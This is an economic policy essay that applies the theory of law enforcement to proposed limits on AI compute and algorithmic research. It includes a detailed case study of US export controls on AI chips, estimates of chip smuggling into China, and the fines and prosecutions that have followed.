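# The economics of enforcing limits on AI computing power and on algorithmic progress

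## Enforcement economics and the inputs to AI development

The economic theory of law enforcement deals with how much a state should spend on catching people who break its rules, and how heavily it should punish those it catches. Economists have used it to study theft, tax evasion, pollution and unsafe workplaces. It also applies to proposals to slow or stop the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), because each would create a rule that somebody must enforce against companies, researchers or states with a reason to break it. Some proposals would limit chips, data centres or training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Others would restrict research, or the files that hold a finished model. How much enforcement costs, and whether it works, depends heavily on which of these the rule covers.

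A data centre that draws 10 megawatts uses about as much electricity as eight thousand American homes. It has room for several thousand specialised chips, which must be manufactured, shipped and paid for. It needs a grid connection or its own generators, and its cooling equipment gives off heat day and night. If a researcher finds a way to train the same model with half the computing power, that idea may matter as much to anyone trying to hold AI back as a second data centre of the same size. But the idea can be written in a notebook, draws no power and passes through no customs post. A legislature can forbid both, but it may not be able to enforce both bans at an acceptable cost.

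### The inputs and the traces they leave

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Skilled people combine the three to produce a trained model.

Computing power, or compute, is measured in two ways. The compute used to train a model is a total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A data center's capacity is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Because chips vary, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A law can use either measure. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty or ban applies, and a compute cap is a ban on using or owning more than a set amount.

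Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in one cluster and a great deal of power. Sellers can withhold chips, unlike methods that have already been published, and inspectors can count chips and operations. A small number of firms also dominate several steps in AI chip production, so a regulator has few parties to watch. The same paper lists weak points, including narrow models that need little compute but may still be dangerous, and the incentive to divert chips, such as by smuggling them past American export controls. Detection also depends on scale, since a few dozen chips are much less conspicuous than a hall full of them.

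Algorithms are the methods, written as source code, that determine what a computer does with its data. In AI, they include the model's architecture and training procedure. Algorithmic progress means improvements that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and it can leave almost no trace. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's large language models, worked with about as much data and compute as researchers already had. An authority monitoring chips and power bills that year would have noticed nothing unusual.

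Anyone who has the data used to train an AI model, much of it text and images from the internet, can copy it without being noticed. Part of the data's production is visible, though, because companies pay large numbers of people to label examples and grade a model's answers. Sastry and colleagues put this business at about $5 billion in 2023.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Using the weights leaves a physical trace only when somebody runs the model for many users at once, because that, like training, takes a great many chips.

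### The decision to violate

The Chicago economist Gary Becker largely created the modern theory of enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) explained crime without special theories of the criminal mind. He argued that offenders have much the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. In his account, a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the best lawful use of the same time and money.

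In its simplest form the model has three quantities. Let g be the gain from a violation. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the violation comes to light and leads to a sanction. Let F be the sanction, the loss that a caught violator bears, whether in money, liberty, a licence or access to a market. The person violates when

g > pF

and economists call the product pF the expected sanction. Suppose a company would gain $30 million from a training run above a legal cap, and would lose $100 million if the regulator caught it. With a 40% chance of detection the expected sanction is $40 million and the company complies. At 20% the expected sanction is $20 million, and the company goes ahead.

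A regulator can also reach an expected sanction of $40 million with a 4% chance of a $1 billion fine. A company that cares only about the average outcome (economists call it risk-neutral) would treat the two threats as equal, but they cost the taxpayer very different amounts. Raising p takes more inspectors, analysts, prosecutors and judges, while raising the fine takes almost none of these. The fine costs society next to nothing, because the treasury gains what the offender loses. With prison, nobody gains what the prisoner loses, and society also pays for the guards and cells. Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to the expected sanction, society does best with p close to zero and F high enough to make up for it.

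Polinsky and Shavell (2005) give the strictest form of the argument in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. If the fine is less than the violator's entire wealth, the state could raise it and cut inspections in proportion without changing behaviour. This would save money, so the smaller fine cannot have been the best one.

In practice, governments check for violations rarely and do not impose enormous fines. Polinsky and Shavell report that American police made an arrest in 13.8% of burglaries, and that the tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995. With a penalty of 20% on top of the unpaid tax, evading a dollar of tax had an expected cost of about two cents. For corporate crime, they cite an estimate that monetary sanctions averaged 33% of the harm, although that figure excludes civil penalties and private lawsuits. They infer that governments could raise many fines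 considerably before reaching any natural limit. That may well be right for parking and tax, but fines for AI violations reach their limits sooner.

### What stops fines from growing

The most obvious limit on fines is the violator's wealth. For the expected fine to equal the harm, the state must set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the harm is $10 billion and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine must be $100 billion. A start-up with a few hundred million dollars in the bank would be bankrupted by a fine of either $1 billion or $100 billion, so the larger fine deters it no more than the smaller one. Economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay a fine as large as the harm.

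There are partial remedies. Where a contractor does the forbidden work for a rich client, Polinsky and Shavell would fine the client, because if the contractor were fined instead, the two together would avoid whatever the contractor could not pay. Prison can punish people who have no money to lose. Polinsky and Shavell see a case for it even against employees of wealthy firms, since the worst an employer can do to its staff is withhold pay and dismiss them. A state can also withdraw a licence or close a market. But each of these penalties also has a maximum, while the harm from a catastrophe has no obvious limit.

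Stigler's 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) raised a different difficulty. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offence to give offenders a reason not to commit a worse one, an effect called marginal deterrence. A compute cap with a single drastic penalty would lack it. If a developer forfeits its licence for exceeding the cap by a tenth, it loses nothing more for exceeding it tenfold. Detection partly corrects for this, because a bigger run uses more chips and power and is easier to find, which raises p even when F stays flat. The same correction doesn't apply to algorithmic ideas, since an important idea in a notebook is no easier to find than a minor one.

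*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) derives the best penalties for an authority that monitors every level of an activity at the same rate but can vary how it prosecutes and punishes. For milder acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does, and some range of very minor acts should be legal. A compute threshold fits this pattern because it imposes no penalty below the line. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale compute unregulated, mainly to protect privacy. However, lenient penalties for minor acts lead some people who would otherwise have complied to commit small violations.

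High fines also give violators a reason to spend more on concealment. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can spend resources to lower their chance of getting caught, and found that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. In the earlier example, a firm that cuts its detection risk from 40% to 20% gains $20 million when the fine is $100 million, and $200 million when the fine is $1 billion. Society loses whatever the firm spends on hiding, and the regulator has to spend more to restore the original chance of detection. The size of the problem depends on the input, because concealing 10 megawatts of power use is expensive and may fail anyway, while keeping quiet about a method costs nothing.

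Then there are mistakes. A false positive is a finding of violation against someone who complied. Write a for the chance that an investigation wrongly clears a violator, and b for the chance that it wrongly condemns an innocent party. Polinsky and Shavell show that the decision to violate then turns on

g > (1 − a − b) pF

With a at 20% and b at 10%, the expected sanction loses 30% of its deterrent force. Wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence. Wrongful convictions weaken it too, because a firm that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by breaking the rule. Stigler had made the same observation and added that such errors reduce public confidence in the enforcement system.

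People who risk being wrongly convicted usually stay well within the legal limit. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take more than the sensible amount of care when an authority measures their conduct with error. If breaches of a compute threshold were strictly punished, cautious developers would give up training runs that the law permits. Enforcers would probably make fewer mistakes with a rule about a quantity, because two honest inspectors will usually agree on the number of chips in a data hall but may well disagree on whether a paper about optimisation counts as forbidden research.

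Evidence on how offenders respond also casts doubt on combining rare checks with huge fines. Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, who compared seven serious crimes across American states. A higher chance of conviction and a harsher punishment both went with fewer offences, and the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, as judges had long believed. The rule g > pF cannot explain this difference, because doubling p raises pF by the same amount as doubling F. Becker's explanation was that offenders enjoy risk. Polinsky and Shavell offer a more ordinary explanation for prison, which is that most of the disgrace comes with the first short spell and offenders give little weight to years in the distant future.

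The comparison covers street crime in one country in the 1960s, and a correlation across states does not establish the cause. A state with a lot of crime may convict a smaller share of offenders because it has too few police. A company with lawyers and a finance department might weigh the size of a penalty and its probability more evenly than a burglar does. Violators act on the perceived probability of punishment. Polinsky and Shavell observe that perceptions can lag behind a change in enforcement by a year or more, and a new rule about AI would have no record of prosecutions from which to judge that probability.

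### How much detection is worth buying

Suppose the sanction cannot exceed W, the largest loss the state can credibly impose on a violator. If we ignore concealment and mistakes for now, the old argument still holds up to W, so the state sets F equal to W and has only p left to choose.

Let each violation do harm h. Let the gains of potential violators have density f(g), with the number of potential violators set to one, so that every total is an average per head. Let c(p) be the cost of achieving detection probability p. Everyone with a gain above pW violates. Social welfare is the gains of those who violate, minus the harm they do, minus the cost of detection:

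∫ (g − h) f(g) dg − c(p), taken over all gains g above pW

Now raise p by a very small amount. The cut-off pW moves up by W times that amount, and the number of people who change their minds is f(pW) times the movement of the cut-off. Each of them gives up a gain of just pW and spares society a harm of h, so the net benefit per person is h − pW. Detection is worth buying until the benefit from a little more of it equals the extra cost:

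(h − pW) f(pW) W = c′(p)

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive this condition for the case in which every examination costs the same, and Polinsky and Shavell give an equivalent version in terms of money spent. Because additional detection always costs something, the right-hand side is positive, so the left-hand side must be positive too. The expected sanction, pW, is therefore smaller than the harm, h, at the optimum, and some people commit violations that costless enforcement would have deterred.

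Polinsky and Shavell explain this with the marginal offender. If the expected sanction were equal to the harm, the last person deterred would be someone whose gain was almost as large as the harm. Deterring that person would achieve almost nothing but still require spending on enforcement. The conclusion holds even for violations that no gain could justify. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, considers acts that society would like to deter entirely, such as tax evasion, and finds that the benefit of deterring everyone is often less than the expense.

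A numerical example shows how strongly the cost of detection affects deterrence. Let gains be spread evenly between 0 and 100, let h be 100, so that no violation is worth its harm, and let the ceiling W be 50. If detection costs 50p² for an input that is easy to see, the condition becomes 50 − 25p = 100p, which gives p = 0.40. The expected sanction is then 20, which deters the 20% of potential violators whose gains are lower. If detection costs ten times as much for a hidden input, or 500p², the condition becomes 50 − 25p = 1000p, p falls to about 0.05, and the rule deters 2.4%. Raising the ceiling to 200 leaves p at 0.40 for the visible input but increases the share deterred to 80%. For the hidden input, the share rises to about 29%.

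| Ceiling on the sanction (W) | Input | Best p | Share deterred | Harm less gains from remaining violations | Cost of detection | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Visible | 0.40 | 20% | 32.0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| 50 | Hidden | 0.05 | 2.4% | 47.6 | 1.2 | 48.8 |
| 200 | Visible | 0.40 | 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 200 | Hidden | 0.14 | 29% | 25.5 | 10.2 | 35.7 |

With no enforcement, the loss would be 50. A ban on the hidden input with the low ceiling reduces that loss by only 1.2, so it is little better than no ban. The state could deter everyone, but with W at 200 this requires p = 0.5. For the hidden input, that costs 125, two and a half times the loss with no enforcement.

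This example counts lawbreakers' gains as a social benefit, but Stigler doubted that society places any value on what a criminal gains from a crime. Leaving those gains out barely changes the result for the hidden input with the low ceiling, where deterrence rises from 2.4% to 2.5%. It matters more where enforcement already works, as with the visible input with the high ceiling, for which full deterrence becomes the best policy.

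The size of the sanction matters much more. If the state could impose a loss of 1,000 on violators of the hidden rule, it would do best to set p at 0.09 and would deter 91% of them. Becker's logic still applies. A rule against something nearly invisible can work if the penalty is enormous, violators can actually suffer it, they do not respond by hiding better, and the authority almost never punishes the wrong person. It is far from clear that any AI rule would meet all these conditions.

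The harm, h, could also be much larger. Many people who want limits on AI have in mind a catastrophe far larger than any private gain. If h is 10,000 instead of 100, saving money on enforcement is no longer a reason to leave violations undeterred. With a ceiling of 200, the state should deter everyone, even for the hidden input and even at a cost of 125. With a ceiling of 50, it should raise detection to certainty, but half of the potential violators would still go ahead because their gains exceed 50 and the state can take no more than 50 from them. When the harm is very large and the violator's stake is limited, there is a limit to how much the state can deter through better detection followed by punishment, however much it spends.

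### Stopping the act beforehand

The alternative is prevention, which makes a violation impossible or stops it before it happens. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when someone acts and who acts. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) follows the same outline and sets out when the state should step in early. For example, if people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch and policing the whole shore is expensive, it makes sense to put up a fence. Similarly, a fine does little to deter a firm that could do enormous damage but owns very little, so a court order to stop may be the best tool available.

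Prevention can be expensive. As Shavell remarks, putting a police officer in the passenger seat of every car would prevent most bad driving, but at an absurd expense. Prevention also requires the state to know in advance which acts are dangerous. When people know more than the state about the danger of their own acts, banning a whole class of acts prohibits many harmless ones, so it is better to wait and punish those who cause harm. The state should act sooner when it knows more than they do.

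AI does not fit neatly into this scheme. Developers generally know more about their own models than regulators do, which is a reason to wait until harm occurs before imposing sanctions. But a bankrupt or defunct company will never pay the sanction. The example with a harm of 10,000 is fairly decisive on this problem, and it favours acting early on the largest risks, even though doing so forbids some things that would have been harmless.

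Whether early action is possible again depends on the input. A chip manufacturer can decline to deliver, and without chips there is no large training run to detect or punish. Securing one file in one building can protect model weights until the first copy gets out. For algorithms, it is hard to say what enforcers would restrict access to, since people in different countries who have never met can have the same idea.

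The state can punish a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, a middle course between preventing the act outright and fining only the harm. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings the actor 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state punishes only when harm occurs, the actor must have at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 cancels a gain of 50. If the state punishes the act every time, assets of 50 are enough. The gap between these two asset requirements widens as the chance of harm falls. A penalty for exceeding a compute threshold punishes the act, so it can deter companies that could never pay for a catastrophe, as long as someone detects the training run.

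### Rules about things an inspector can see

Punishing an act requires defining it in a way that an inspector can check. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory whose pollution depends on whether it has a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gas, and on how carefully the staff maintain it. An inspector can easily confirm that the scrubber is installed, but maintenance is harder to verify, so the rule covers only installation and the firm has too little reason to maintain the scrubber.

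Supporters of compute thresholds are worried about what a model can do, but they propose regulating an input, the number of computing operations, because it can be counted. Developers under such a rule still have an incentive to get more capability from the compute they may lawfully use, and a tight cap strengthens that incentive. The rule also limits capability less over time, at a rate that depends on algorithmic progress.

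A rule that charged developers for all harm, whatever its source, would not have this gap. Polinsky and Shavell count that as an advantage of strict liability, under which the injurer pays regardless of fault. But strict liability only works on someone who can pay. A regulator facing a potentially ruinous technology is therefore left with the visible proxy, which is justified because it is cheap to enforce. In the numerical example, a rule on the visible input stopped about eight times as many violators as one on the hidden input when the ceiling was 50, and nearly three times as many when it was 200. A visible proxy can track the real danger fairly poorly and still do more good than a perfectly targeted rule that nobody can enforce.

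### Violators who report themselves

Enforcement gets cheaper if violators come forward. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a violator faces a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, and so expects to lose $100. If the state lowers the fine to $99 for anyone who confesses, violators will confess, and the rule will deter almost as well as before.

Kaplow and Shavell proved the general version, that for any scheme with some chance of detection and no reporting, there is a scheme with reporting that produces the same behaviour for less money. Reporting saves money because inspectors need to examine only those who deny a violation. If four in five people would violate and all four report it, only a fifth of the population remains to be checked. The saving is greatest when deterrence is weakest, because more people then have violations to report. Reporting can also help limit the damage.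 A company that promptly reports a toxic leak makes it easier to contain, and American law makes it a separate offence not to report certain releases of hazardous substances. A developer's report of an oversized training run could bring the same benefit if it came before the model was put to use.

Self-reporting does not always reduce enforcement costs. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an officer waiting by the roadside for speeding drivers costs the same whether or not some of them report themselves. The same would be true of a satellite search for undeclared data centres. More importantly, violators confess only when the fine for confessing is no higher than the expected sanction. For the visible input with the high ceiling, the state in the example could set that fine as high as 80. For the hidden input with the low ceiling, it could set it no higher than about 2.4, which is close to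 an amnesty. Self-reporting therefore saves money mainly where detection is already good.

When an input leaves no physical trace, the violator's colleagues are the people most likely to know about a violation. Shavell notes that the state can pay private parties for what they know. Polinsky and Shavell warn that a reward open to anyone may attract wasteful effort, much as a common fishing ground attracts too many boats. A reward can raise p for research in a laboratory of two hundred people, any of whom might talk, but not for the researcher with the notebook, who works alone.

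## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Chips are a visible input, so this should be one of the easier limits on AI to enforce. It also has the longest record, with four years of rules, prosecutions, fines and black-market prices. Smugglers have probably moved several hundred thousand chips into China, and the record is detailed enough to show roughly why smuggling was profitable.

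### The rules from 2022 to 2026

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending listed goods to listed destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels, and a year later it tightened the limits. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20 too. The US lifted this restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. By spring 2026, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026), Nvidia was starting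 to make the more powerful H200 for Chinese customers.

The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Before it, Chinese companies could generally rent computing power from data centres abroad without breaking American law. Now a data centre that supplies them with a significant amount needs a licence for its chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. This lets the bureau refuse a doubtful shipment instead of trying to trace it afterwards. Companies with an American parent are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

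Congress may soon add more controls. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package when the article was published on 9 December.

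### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers only hardware that entered the country and leaves out computing power that Chinese firms rented elsewhere.

The estimate combines two methods. One tracks diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

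The other method is based on resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for the chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. The median estimate is 700,000, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined figure gives more weight to diversion but is still closer to the resale estimate, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median.

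Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. About 141,000 H100-equivalents come from a prosecution involving servers made by the American company Supermicro. Another 111,000 come from press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers the Megaspeed figure very uncertain and allows that possibly none of the missing chips went to China. The Business Times reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

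The share of smuggling that goes undetected matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggled volume has been detected, with a 90% range of 10 to 80% in the text but 10 to 60% in a footnote. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI took it from research on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It considered these better guides than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier shipments.

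The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, as a rough reconstruction shows. Adding three-quarters of the Supermicro figure (the midpoint of Epoch AI's range), half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases, then deducting a fifth for reporting errors, leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents. If these are 25% of the true flow, the total is about 610,000. At 80% it is 190,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million, so varying the detection rate alone can produce almost the whole interval. The resale method provides a check because it does not use this rate. Its median of 700,000 implies that 22% of the flow came to light, which is close to the 25% used above, but its interval is compatible with anything from 7% to 66%.

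In an earlier report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000, but it took much of its resale model from CNAS, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warned that sellers' claims are probably unreliable.

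At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed that smugglers were moving computers with its chips into China, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia had previously said that it had found no evidence of diversion. It stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after its staff got the impression during inspections that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. The testimony does not estimate the volume of smuggling.

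### Fines, prison and the cases so far

The maximum civil penalty for an export control violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2026 that this was not enough to punish and deter violators, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

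That month the government imposed the maximum penalty, $252 million, on Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) states that the company shipped about $126 million of equipment to a restricted Chinese customer in 2021 and 2022 without a licence. The penalty was the second largest in the bureau's history and came about four years after the shipments. Applied Materials also agreed to audits of its compliance programme, and the managers responsible no longer work there.

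Individuals who conspire to violate the export control law face up to 20 years in prison, and those who conspire to smuggle goods face up to five. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the largest case, which prosecutors brought in March 2026 against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan office manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and broker Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and government inspectors.

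Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Among the smaller cases, Epoch AI's entry for the firm Hao Global lists 1,776 H100s and draws on a plea agreement.

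Most of the other cases are still only accusations. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), prosecutors accuse the owner of a Californian technology company of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. Three other people face charges over two orders for servers. Gerut reports that both orders fell through, the first because a supplier's own compliance checks stopped it. On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department charged a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to supply Megaspeed and its customers, as Oreskovic reported in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia. Epoch AI's total treats the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate flows, but the charges suggest they may overlap. If some of the same servers appear in both,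 the alleged 282,000 counts them twice.

### The smuggler's sum

Smuggling is profitable if the gain from resale exceeds the expected fine under these penalties. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a smuggler buys a batch of chips at the manufacturer's price, V, the gain is therefore between 0.5V and V, ignoring transport and other costs. The maximum civil fine is 2V, so if p is the probability of receiving it, the expected fine is 2pV. Smuggling is profitable when p is below 0.25 at the lower resale price, or below 0.5 at the higher one.

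| Resale price | Gain | Expected fine at p = 0.10 | Expected fine at p = 0.25 | Break-even p, fine of 2V | Break-even p, fine of 4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5V | 0.5V | 0.2V | 0.5V | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2V | 1.0V | 0.2V | 0.5V | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If Epoch AI's 25% were the chance of a fine, smugglers would break even on average at the lower resale price and come out well ahead at the higher one. The break-even chance varies considerably across reported deals. In one case Epoch AI lists, chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million, so a 53% chance of the maximum fine would have cancelled the expected profit. In another, $180 million of chips sold for $230 million, and a 14% chance would have been enough.

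But 25% is the share of smuggled volume that journalists or officials have noticed, and a smuggler loses nothing until a court or agency acts. If half of the detected volume leads to a sanction, p is 0.125 and the expected fine is 0.25V, half the gain at the lower resale price. Delay weakens the fine further. If a smuggler can earn 10% a year on the money, a fine of 2V due in four years, roughly the interval in the Applied Materials case, is worth about 1.37V today, and the break-even probability rises from 0.25 to 0.37. At 20% a year it rises to 0.52, and with a resale price of 2V even a certain fine would not quite deter smuggling.

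If a court orders forfeiture of the sale proceeds on top of the fine, a smuggler who sold at 1.5V loses 3.5V, and the break-even probability falls to 0.14. Courts can also take goods that have not yet left the country. In a Florida case Gerut describes, officers disrupted two shipments, and the government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips from one of them.

All of this assumes that the smuggler can pay the fine. A firm that starts with V and sells at 1.5V owns less than the 2V fine after its first deal. If it loses everything when caught, it breaks even when p, the probability of being caught, is one third, and raising the fine does not deter it further. A shell company whose owners have already withdrawn the money is judgment-proof by design, so neither a fine nor forfeiture from the company will deter those owners. Applied Materials, by contrast, has factories, customers and shareholders,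 so it can be made to pay in full.

Most of the deterrence against smugglers must therefore come from prison. At p = 0.10, with a fine of 2V and a resale price of 1.5V, a prison sentence deters only if it feels at least as bad as losing another 3V. For $1 million of chips that is $3 million, and most people would probably pay more than that to avoid several years in prison. For $500 million of servers it is $1.5 billion. The maximum term does not grow with the shipment, so prison deters small smugglers better than large ones, which is Stigler's problem of marginal deterrence again. However, a large scheme needs many people, and a broker on commission risks the same sentence for a small share of the profit.

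Prison also deters only people the state can arrest. The United States cannot arrest the final buyers in China or some of the intermediaries. Taiwan, where two of the Supermicro defendants come from, is moving towards its own five-year sentences for such exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

Combining these corrections gives a rough estimate of the shortfall. Suppose that 25% of smuggling is detected, half of the detected cases lead to a sanction after four years, and the court collects both the fine and the proceeds. At a 10% discount rate, the expected loss is about 0.30V, against a gain of 0.5V. To close that gap, a prison sentence would have to be as bad for the smuggler as losing about another 2.4V. It would have to be considerably worse if the smuggler used a shell company instead of a solvent one.

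### Raising the odds and the fines

In 2025 the government spent very little on detection compared with the size of the trade. CNAS put the bureau's budget that year at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. CNAS also estimated that smugglers had made around $140 million in just three reported cases. Gerut reports that Congress has since added $44 million, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, with enough positions to double the export control workforce.

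CNAS argues that more enforcement would probably pay for itself through fines. The bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026. But at least $347 million of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence Design Systems, a design-software company that admitted transferring technology to a Chinese university. Both are large, solvent firms, and neither case involved smuggled AI chips, so the total is weak evidence of what the bureau could collect from chip smugglers. The stronger argument for a bigger budget is that raising p from 0.10 to 0.25 more than doubles the expected sanction in the calculation above.

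Paying informants might raise p more cheaply. CNAS proposes rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalty and has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2011. A scheme that moves thousands of servers needs buyers, warehouse staff, shippers and accountants, so many people know about it. With a fine of 2V, a 30% reward would be 0.6V, more than the entire profit from smuggling at a resale price of 1.5V. Even a 10% reward, 0.2V, would exceed an equal share of that profit among three partners, so partners would have good reason to distrust each other if the programme accepted reports from participants. Collection is again the weak point, because informants would receive nothing if the fine went unpaid. A reward fund financed by penalties on solvent firms would avoid this.

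A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would create such a programme. A separate House bill would double the maximum fine based on a transaction's value, to four times that value, and raise the fixed amount in the statute from $300,000 to $1.2 million, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim have introduced a Senate counterpart (Office of Senator John Kennedy, *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*). Legislation to raise fines was still pending in September 2026, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, published *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*. None of these bills is among the three export-control measures in the House's defence package.

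As the table shows, a fine of 4V would halve the break-even probability, but only for violators with 4V to lose, which in practice means manufacturers, distributors and established cloud companies. This could still be useful, since these firms control the supply and can turn away suspicious buyers. Oreskovic reports that Huang told senators diversion probably happens at the level of the "customer's customer's customer". A larger fine would give sellers more reason to look that far down the chain, provided the law held them responsible for what they found there or failed to look for. CNAS recommends stricter checks on buyers, along with location checks built into the chips.

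### Smuggling as a taxed trade

Enforcement that fails to stop a trade can still make it more expensive. *Risks and Prices* (1986), by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, applies this idea to drug enforcement. Dealers charge buyers more to compensate for the risk of arrest, prison and losing their goods. Enforcement therefore works like a tax, reducing consumption to the extent that higher prices deter buyers.

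The markup on smuggled chips gives some idea of how large the tax is. Since smugglers stay in business, their expected losses from sanctions must be less than the 50 to 100% they add to the price. Those losses are probably much less, because the markup also covers transport, middlemen and any extra profit from scarcity. Buyers also face drawbacks beyond the higher price. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, which matters for large clusters.

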